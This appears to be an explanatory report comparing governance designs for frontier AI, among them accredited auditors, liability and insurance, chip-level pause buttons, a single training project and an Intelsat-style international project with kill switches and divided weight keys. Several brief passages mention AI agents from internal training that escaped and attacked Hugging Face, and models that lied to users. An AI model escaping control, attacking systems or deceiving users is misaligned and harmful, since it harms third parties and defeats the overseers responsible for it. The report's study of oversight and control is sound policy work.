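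Congress has also compromised between a single national standard and separate state standards. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter ones, which other states can then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards. A similar AI law would cut compliance costs and keep one independent source of stricter rules, though it would give California even more influence. National politics could also disrupt the arrangement, as happened in 2025 when Congress and President Trump cancelled several of California's permissions for its car standards.

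## Oversight by accredited auditors, standards boards and insurers

A government can decide what AI developers must achieve and leave private bodies to check that they achieve it, instead of testing models itself. This appeals to people who think officials know too little about AI, and to people who don't want one public office to hold every company's secrets. The proposals range from competing private regulators to a single board that writes standards for the whole industry.

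### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government first chooses a required outcome, for example that no more than one in a thousand attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon succeeds. It then licenses private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, and each develops its own way of achieving the outcome. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements. The government checks the regulators' results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fails its tests.

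A developer can leave a clumsy regulator for one with better technology, so regulators have a reason to invest in new methods. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that they don't compete on how well they protect the public, because each must meet the government's targets to keep its licence. In theory, this stops them from attracting customers by being lenient.

This works best when the government can see the outcome. If it wants fewer crashes by driverless cars, it can count crashes. But suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its customers at 0.1%, while a lenient one lets it reach 1%. After ten years, the lenient regulator would still have a 90% chance of a spotless record. The government would have to judge both by testing their customers' models, which takes the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

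How the government rewards regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to compare payment schemes and warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave well while a regulator was watching closely, so the regulator would earn nothing for its effort and would stop watching so closely. It is better to always pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The model assumes a government strong enough to stop any company from deploying advanced AI without a regulator.

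The market could also be very small. If three regulators served five frontier developers, each would have at most three customers, and a regulator with two might lose half its income by displeasing either.

### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Companies could already hire independent testers, as CIO Dive points out, but the state had no system for recognising them. The table summarises both laws, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

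| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors covered | "Independent verification organizations", which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks | Anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI |
| The state's job | Publish criteria for recognising these bodies, and procedures for dropping them, by January 2028 | Open a public registry by January 2029, and remove auditors that break the rules |
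| What is compulsory | Nothing for developers, who don't have to hire one | Registration for auditors, from January 2029 |
| Main safeguard | Developers may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result | Auditors can't assess their own work or seek a job with the developer during the audit |

Neither law requires developers to buy audits, so California has the licensing part of a regulatory market but no rule that creates customers for the auditors. Some demand may come from Illinois, where compulsory audits begin in 2028.

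The safeguards also have gaps. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a developer for a year after auditing it. Under the final law, they can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The audit report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. But the report must list anything important that the auditor couldn't examine, and the auditor must keep it for ten years, so investigators may be able to find a damaging report that the developer ignored.

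The legislature also weakened the legal protection that a developer would gain from passing. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have let a developer defeat a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that an approved body had certified its model. A later draft would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The early drafts would have given developers a much stronger reason to seek certification, but also a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier.

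### A board that writes the standards

Auditors need a standard to check companies against. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks AI companies have already built much of what they need to govern themselves. Microsoft, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis argues that the industry lacks both a written standard for frontier developers and independent auditors who can verify that each company meets it.

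His precedent is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and they ran it themselves for about 25 years. Then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became independent of the industry that paid for them. Board members began working full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who sits on the board but no say in the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards.

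Gadinis prefers this to a federal agency, whose head the president could probably dismiss after *Trump v. Slaughter*. His example shows that experts can write rules without taking orders from a government. However, the process took 28 years, the club reformed only after a regulator rejected its work, and companies have to follow the standards because governments require it.

AI safety is harder to standardise than accounting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top score on a test, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a system may change after it passes. A good standard also doesn't guarantee a good auditor. An independent board wrote the American accounting standards, yet the energy company Enron hid its debts under them and its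 auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts.

### A FINRA for AI

Brokers in the United States answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar AI regulator, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the regulator would answer to the SEC and let AI companies and Wall Street firms help set safety standards. Gadinis describes the Treasury's plan as one for a body that reports to a Treasury official. In either case the president could probably dismiss whoever supervised it.

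Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal three days before the plan became public. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and a board of technical experts would have them tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

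Their enthusiasm is one reason to ask who would write the rules. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulators can be only one part of AI regulation, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. Bessent seems to share some of this concern. He told a House committee in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

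FINRA protects itself by having more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can have conflicts of interest too. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund whoever defines what counts as safe. This seems sensible, because paying for a laboratory gives a company less influence over the result than paying whoever decides what counts as a pass.

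Unlike FINRA, an AI regulator could produce findings that are national security secrets, and its access to unreleased models from every major company would attract foreign spies. Stronger links with the intelligence agencies might protect the regulator but make it less independent.

The draft executive order for a self-regulator stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September is much weaker. Each company hires its own auditor and, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a committee of its own directors is responsible for making it fix any problems.

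### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could examine models during training and internal testing, long before an ordinary audit of a finished product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped at that earlier stage, and an evaluator working inside OpenAI might have noticed the problem sooner.

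However, evaluators can judge only what they see. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under agreements that restrict what evaluators can disclose. The pledges alone don't prevent a company from ending an embedded evaluator's arrangement after an embarrassing discovery, or give anyone outside the company a right to hear about it. Both protections would strengthen the evaluator's position.

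Evaluators may also start to think like the companies that host them. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors, some of whom worked on site, had deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reduces this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. AI companies could accept a similar rule, but few people have the skills to replace an evaluator who moves on.

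### Auditors who depend on their customers

Credit rating agencies are the usual example cited against letting companies pay for their own assessment. Before 2008, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid agencies to rate the bundles, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. Many bundles with the highest rating later lost most of their value.

Shopping around for an auditor can produce bad results even if every auditor is honest. If each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, a developer that can try five and show only the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass. Under AB 1405 a developer could do this, since nobody has to publish the unfavourable reports. Making developers disclose every audit they commission would remove much of the advantage, but disclosure wouldn't help if auditors became lenient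 to win the next contract.

**Assigned auditors.** The most direct remedy is for someone other than the audited company to choose the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required pollution audits. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some emissions to check their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report emissions as within the limit when they exceeded it, and the factories cut their pollution.

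This is strong evidence that the way auditors get their work affects their honesty. But the experiment introduced several changes at once, so it can't show that assigning auditors would have worked without the repeat measurements. Those measurements were possible because a second inspector can go back to a chimney with the same instrument. A second team testing an AI model may disagree with the first because it tried different questions.

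Assignment is also hard to get through a legislature. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign some credit rating work, but Congress replaced the proposal with a study in the final law, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

Under a regulator's veto, companies still choose their auditors, but a public body can reject the choice, repeat the tests or cancel a pass. A licence alone isn't enough, since the SEC had officially recognised the largest rating agencies for decades before 2008 but supervised them very little. Inspection seems to work better. After Enron, Congress set up a public board to inspect company auditors, including foreign ones with clients on American markets. Some countries kept its inspectors out, and the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors who could expect an inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more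 weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those who couldn't.

His results support inspecting auditors, which is a smaller power than overruling them. A veto over individual AI models would work much like government licensing, and the regulator would need its own experts to use the veto well.

An auditor that may have to pay for its mistakes has a reason to be careful. In 2010 Congress made it easier for some investors to sue credit rating agencies by removing a legal protection. In response, the agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings in official documents for new bonds. Part of the bond market froze, and the SEC quickly agreed not to enforce the rule that required the ratings. A later study found that after the new law the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, without becoming more accurate.

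AI auditors could make the same threat if only two or three of them were able to test a frontier model, because developers who need to pass an audit couldn't do without them. Of the three remedies, assignment has the strongest evidence for this problem and liability has the weakest.

### Making developers pay for the risk

Liability can also fall on developers themselves. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, the risk would cost it an average of $100 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save it $50 million a year, so it would have reason to spend $30 million a year on one. No official has to know what the precaution is, which is why liability appeals to Buterin and others who want to leave decisions with the companies.

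But a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, the same risk costs it only $20 million a year. The precaution would save it only $10 million, so it would rather not spend $30 million on it.

Compulsory insurance could fix this by making the developer buy cover for the full $100 billion. An insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year, and could halve the premium for a developer that took the precaution. It might also send its own inspectors. The state would only have to check that every developer had a policy and that the insurer could pay.

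The second condition is difficult to meet. A loss of $100 billion is roughly what insurers paid for Hurricane Katrina in today's money, one of the costliest insured disasters in history. Insurers also rely on having many customers who don't all claim at once. If 1,000 hospitals each have a separate 1% chance of an AI accident each year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they all use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in it causes accidents at all of them, the insurer will face no claims in most years and 1,000 claims in about one year in a hundred. It must keep enough money to pay them all, which makes the cover much more expensive.

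Insurers have long records of fires and car crashes but none of AI catastrophes, so they would also have to guess how likely a catastrophe is. Their prices would therefore depend heavily on the same tests and auditors that the other designs rely on.

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. The United States now makes the owner of each large plant buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. This gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety. They also inspect each other through an institute that the industry founded after Three Mile Island, and the results affect their insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that the institute worked partly because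 companies feared what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would do if it failed.

No pool is large enough to cover the worst disasters, and nobody could sue after human extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests charging developers for these risks when they cause smaller accidents. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage, and the developer's carelessness also created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A court could add $100 million to the award, which is the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. This would give developers a reason to worry about catastrophes they could never pay for, but courts would have to estimate probabilities on which experts disagree widely. A company whose first serious accident was the catastrophe would also never pay the extra charge.

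American courts may be able to hold AI companies accountable without a new law. According to Baker Botts, one of the Super Intelligence Force's tasks is to consider whether existing liability laws allow this.

### How much government each design still needs

None of these designs works without a public authority, although some need much less of one than a licensing agency would.

| Design | What private bodies do | What government still has to do |
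| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory market | Write the detailed requirements and check companies | Set outcomes, make companies hire a regulator, and know enough to catch bad regulators |
| California's two laws | Carry out audits | Recognise and register auditors; an audit duty would need another law |
| Standards board | Write the standard and audit against it | Make companies comply, and approve or reject board members |
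| FINRA-style body | Write rules, test models and discipline members | Make companies join, and supervise the body's rules and penalties |
| Embedded evaluators | Observe and test from inside | Guarantee access and protect evaluators who report problems |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Price the risk and inspect customers | Run courts, require cover and deal with losses too large for insurers |

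A FINRA-style body comes closest to an ordinary central regulator, because there would be only one and every developer would have to join. American courts may also limit how much the government can leave to it without supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't exercise that much government power on its own. A private board that could keep an AI model off the market would face the same objection.

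The standards board requires a less powerful central authority, because officials who can only veto its members can't order it to approve a friend's model. A president could still pressure it through whichever federal agency enforced its standard. Accounting standards are less exposed to such pressure because authorities from several countries hold the veto, and because so many governments require the standards that no single government can make them irrelevant. An AI standards board would lack these protections if only the US government recognised its rules.

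## Dividing control over the most powerful systems

Audits and liability can punish a company or government for misusing a powerful AI system, but they leave the system under its physical control. Whoever runs the data centre can ignore an auditor until somebody intervenes, and by then it may be too late. Some designs therefore divide control so that no single party can start, use or keep running the most powerful AI. These designs still need a lot of coordination, but they try to avoid creating a central body that could use the AI against everyone else.

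### A pause built into the chips

Buterin's last resort, if liability proves too weak, is a temporary cut in the world's computing power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) suggests a cut of 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare at a critical moment. The more advanced of his versions would work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted component into every industrial AI chip, but not into consumer devices.
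2. Every week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each sign a message that allows computing to continue.
3. The component checks for all three signatures and lets the chip run for another week.
4. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, all the chips stop.

The same signatures would work on every chip, so the bodies couldn't stop one company and spare another. They could still withhold a signature from the public and secretly give it to a favoured army. Buterin suggests that chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. His distrust of armies is presumably why he also wants a signatory without military ties.

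In December 2025, Buterin recommended a "pause button" of this kind in response to Senator Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for such a moratorium in March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office.

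A moratorium slows AI immediately, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, while a pause button has little effect on developers until somebody presses it. But pressing it would stop people from using AI as well as training it. A hospital that rented industrial chips to read scans would lose them at the same moment as a laboratory training a dangerous model. The more an economy depended on AI, the harder it would be for any of the bodies to withhold its signature.

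The chips could also stop by accident. If each body failed to provide its signature one week in a thousand, because of a cyberattack or an internal dispute, they would shut down worldwide in about one year in seven.

The button would be useless until locked chips had replaced most of the old ones. If industrial AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, the button could cut computing power by 90% after a little more than three years and by 99% after between six and seven, or sooner if owners scrapped or refitted their old chips. Even a 90% cut might not stop all frontier training. If one frontier training run took 2% of the world's computing power, the remaining 10% would be enough for five, provided that somebody could gather the unlocked chips in a few places.

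Owners would have the chips for years, so the lock would have to resist tampering by a hostile government's engineers. Buterin proposes verifying it with random inspections, which would require armies to let inspectors into their data centres.

He calls the scheme a stopgap because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. Its great advantage over export controls is that it treats all countries alike, so a government that fears its rivals would give up no more than they do.

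### One project that may only train

Forethought's paper on a single Western AGI project prompted a compromise proposal in which one project would do all the largest pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The project would also test its models for catastrophic risks and do any later training needed for these two jobs, including training AI agents to help with its research. It would be closely monitored and legally barred from all other business. More than five companies would adapt its models, build products and sell access to them.

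The companies would compete for customers, but they couldn't race to build larger models, because only the project could increase the computing power used in pre-training. The project couldn't lobby politicians or use its AI to shape public opinion. But it would still be the only supplier, so someone else would have to set the price the companies paid.

European electricity law generally requires a similar separation between companies that run long-distance power lines and those that generate power, so that the grid companies have no power stations of their own to favour. But a grid company can't do much with electricity it keeps for itself, whereas the training project would have the world's most capable AI and permission to use it for research. The monitors would have to distinguish permitted research from a plan to seize power, possibly with help from the same AI. According to the proposal,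 more work is needed to show whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

The plan also assumes that most of a model's ability comes from pre-training. If the project uses nine units of computing power to train a model and each company adds one unit of further training, the companies compete over only a tenth of the computing power behind each finished product. If further training grew to nine units, they would compete over half of it, and the race between them would resume. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal training and evaluations, and the plan would still leave some of that kind of work to the companies.

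The companies also need a way to adapt the models. If the project gives them copies of the weights, thieves have more places to steal them from. If it keeps the weights and lets the companies adapt them on its own computers, it can cut off any company, which is the kind of power the plan was supposed to deny it.

If there were only one project, a mistake in its method would affect every product. Commenters on Forethought's paper disagreed about whether this had happened to nuclear fusion. One claimed that supporters of a single design, the large doughnut-shaped reactor called a tokamak, won most government funding for about half a century, and that better designs may have gone undiscovered. Another thought that fusion had mainly been held back by inadequate magnets and electronics, and that the difficulty of the problem had caused the centralisation. The example is too disputed to prove much,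 but AI developers have at least as much reason as fusion researchers to try several methods, since nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

A project that belongs to several governments is harder for any one of them to misuse. People who propose one often model it on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites, is a better model because people would use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, not for war or science.

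Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets this out in a draft treaty. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. Taiwan would not be a founder, because making it one might keep China away. Large companies could buy non-voting shares.

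Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved. Non-member countries that didn't try to train a model above that limit would get access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Any other non-member would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. The draft treaty reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would go on sale in stages. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought also wants six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, but the treaty omits this condition.

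The omission could give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself from the first day. Until the project sold any of the 23%, the United States would own 52 of the 77 shares issued, or 67.5%, which would be enough if only issued shares counted. Selling the shares to companies wouldn't reduce that majority, because companies can't vote. The consent of six founders is therefore the only dependable limit on American power in the plan. That consent wouldn't be needed to start a training run, which is not on the list of major decisions, although the project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

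The plan would divide control through hardware and encryption as well as votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that only six founders together could unlock them.

Mathematicians have known how to divide a key like this since 1979. A computer picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the secret key. Each founder gets one other point on its curve. Any six of these points determine the curve and therefore the key, while any five are compatible with every possible key.

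Protecting the weights is harder once the model is in use, because chips normally need them unencrypted to run it. After six founders approved one use, whoever controlled the data centre could copy the weights unless the hardware prevented it. Forethought recommends the scheme only "if technically feasible".

The United States might also refuse to let eight other governments switch off data centres on its soil. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only those. If the United States seized the project, the other founders could reduce the project's computing power but not stop it.

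**Getting countries to join and stay.** The United States would share the cost and secure its supply of chips while keeping most of the control. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that chipmakers need. Forethought admits such threats are very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

A commenter on the earlier paper thought the case for merging American and Chinese projects was stronger than the case for merging American ones, because the US government can regulate its own companies but not China's. Someone else doubted that governments would put more effort into a shared project than into secret national ones. The treaty's trade penalties work only if members can detect secret training runs.

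Intelsat started with temporary agreements, under which an American company had about 61% of the votes. Permanent agreements reduced the American share in the 1970s. The AGI treaty would also be temporary at first, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045. The United States had a reason to keep bargaining over Intelsat because it needed other countries to use the satellites. But a government that controlled AGI might not need anyone's cooperation by the time the permanent terms were negotiated.

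The author calls the plan his best guess and says many of its details are surely wrong. He tentatively prefers it to the alternatives but worries about slow and poor decisions, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be. He has become more hesitant since first writing it because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial pressure will make AI safe. The project would spend three or ten times as much on its training runs as anyone otherwise would, to build a large enough lead to slow down later. If the lead turned out to be small, the project would have brought AGI closer without gaining enough time to slow down.

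### How many approvals?

Requiring six of the nine founders to agree is a compromise between the risk of abuse and the risk of deadlock. Suppose that each founder has a 20% chance of supporting a wrongful use of the AI, such as spying on a rival's citizens, and a 20% chance of blocking a justified use, perhaps because it wants a concession on trade. If the founders decide independently, the chances that the group approves a wrongful use or blocks a justified one depend on how many founders must agree.

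| Founders who must agree | Wrongful use goes ahead | Justified use is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | Less than 0.001% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 | Less than 0.001% | 87% |

The extremes are bad here too, as they are when any one judge can launch or veto a project. Requiring six approvals instead of five makes wrongful use about a sixth as likely and deadlock about four times as likely, so six is better if a wrongful use would do far more harm than a delay.

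However, close allies don't decide independently. If the five English-speaking founders always vote together, they need only one of the other four to reach six votes. The chance of a wrongful use then rises from 0.3% to 12%. The chance that the founders block a justified use rises from 9% to 20%, because when the five refuse, only four votes remain. A project with fewer founders who really disagree could be safer than one with many who follow the same leader.

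The outcome of a deadlock also matters. In Buterin's scheme, computing stops. In the international project, a deadlock over deployment keeps a model from the public, but the United States could still continue much of the project's other work with its simple majority. A kill switch that any founder can use resembles the first row of the table. If each founder has a 20% chance of stopping the project for a bad reason, there is an 87% chance that at least one does.

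Buterin could make accidental shutdowns much rarer by requiring only two of the three signatures. At the earlier failure rate, they would happen in about one year in 6,000 instead of one in seven. But two bodies with military ties could then keep the chips running against the third's wishes.

### What each party can do alone

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) look for steps that can be taken now, since a treaty or a new kind of chip could take years. They call their scheme polycentric because companies, governments, investors and customers each already have some control over frontier AI. Yet as far as they can tell, no laboratory has named anyone outside the company who can stop anything it does.

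They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it? An answer must include a named person, a date and a number that others can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that there hasn't been one.

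A laboratory can publish its answers next week without revealing how its models work. Legislatures can make publishing these answers a condition of military budgets, and investors can vote against companies that refuse to answer. A hospital can refuse to buy from those companies, and can name a staff member who may overrule the AI. Developers of open models can publish the same information, but once they release the weights, there is no company where an outside supervisor could work.

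Laboratories would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose that a new model is ready every six months and that one team, checking them in order, needs eight months for each. It finishes checking the first model eight months after the model's completion, and the delay grows by two months with each model. By the sixth, the delay is 18 months and three newer models already exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat such figures as a warning and not as a measure of safety, since the speed of a review does not show how good it was.

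Publication alone gives nobody a new veto. A laboratory could answer fully by admitting that only its chief executive, and no outsider, can stop a training run. Customers might then go elsewhere, but this is far from certain. In the discussion of Forethought's paper, one commenter who worries a lot about AI safety admitted switching to more capable models even though those models lied. One person's behaviour is weak evidence, but if people who worry about safety won't give up capability for it, other customers probably won't either.

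Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, as the next step, a contract between the laboratories and an independent body. A supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, could stop training runs above a certain size, the release of models above a certain capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. These powers would take effect only after an agreed number of laboratories had signed. This partly solves the prisoner's dilemma, because no company has to stop alone, but a company can still gain by signing and later leaving the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the contract would bind companies least when it was most needed, and that lasting oversight will need a law.

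The power to stop a system is also worthless if its holder never uses it. The Swiss banking supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power. Under the plan, the AI supervisor's decisions not to act would be recorded and reviewed, which should make such hesitation harder to hide.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could profit if companies adopted their plan. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also proposes a polycentric system of checks and balances, but counts some AI systems as a separate centre of power alongside people, the state and companies.

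### The four designs compared

| Design | Who can say yes | Who can say no | If one party defects | What people must first invent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause built into chips | Three international bodies together, every week | Any one of them | A body that refuses to sign stops everyone; a country that breaks the locks keeps computing | A lock that resists governments, and inspections that armies accept |
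| Training-only project | The project for pre-training, and each company for its own products | Whoever monitors the project, if the law lets them | The project can cut off a company, but no company could match a project that broke the rules | Monitoring that can tell research from misuse |
| International project | The United States for ordinary decisions; two-thirds of votes, and ideally six founders, for major ones | On major decisions, the United States or, with the founders' condition, any four founders; any founder by kill switch | The others can switch off data centres and withhold their parts of the key | Hardware that keeps weights secret while a model runs |
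| *Who Can Say No?* | Each laboratory, as now | Its own staff at first; later a supervisor under contract | Others can withhold money or business, but can't stop it | Almost nothing for publication; a trusted independent body for the contract |

In these designs, only chip locks and divided keys could restrain a government that had decided to break its promises. But they don't yet work well enough, and the people they would restrain would have to agree to install them. Governments could require locks on new chips before agreeing on who should hold the keys, because the locks take years to spread and do nothing until somebody activates them. But whoever could activate them first would have great power over everyone else, so the choice of keyholders would soon become the main dispute.
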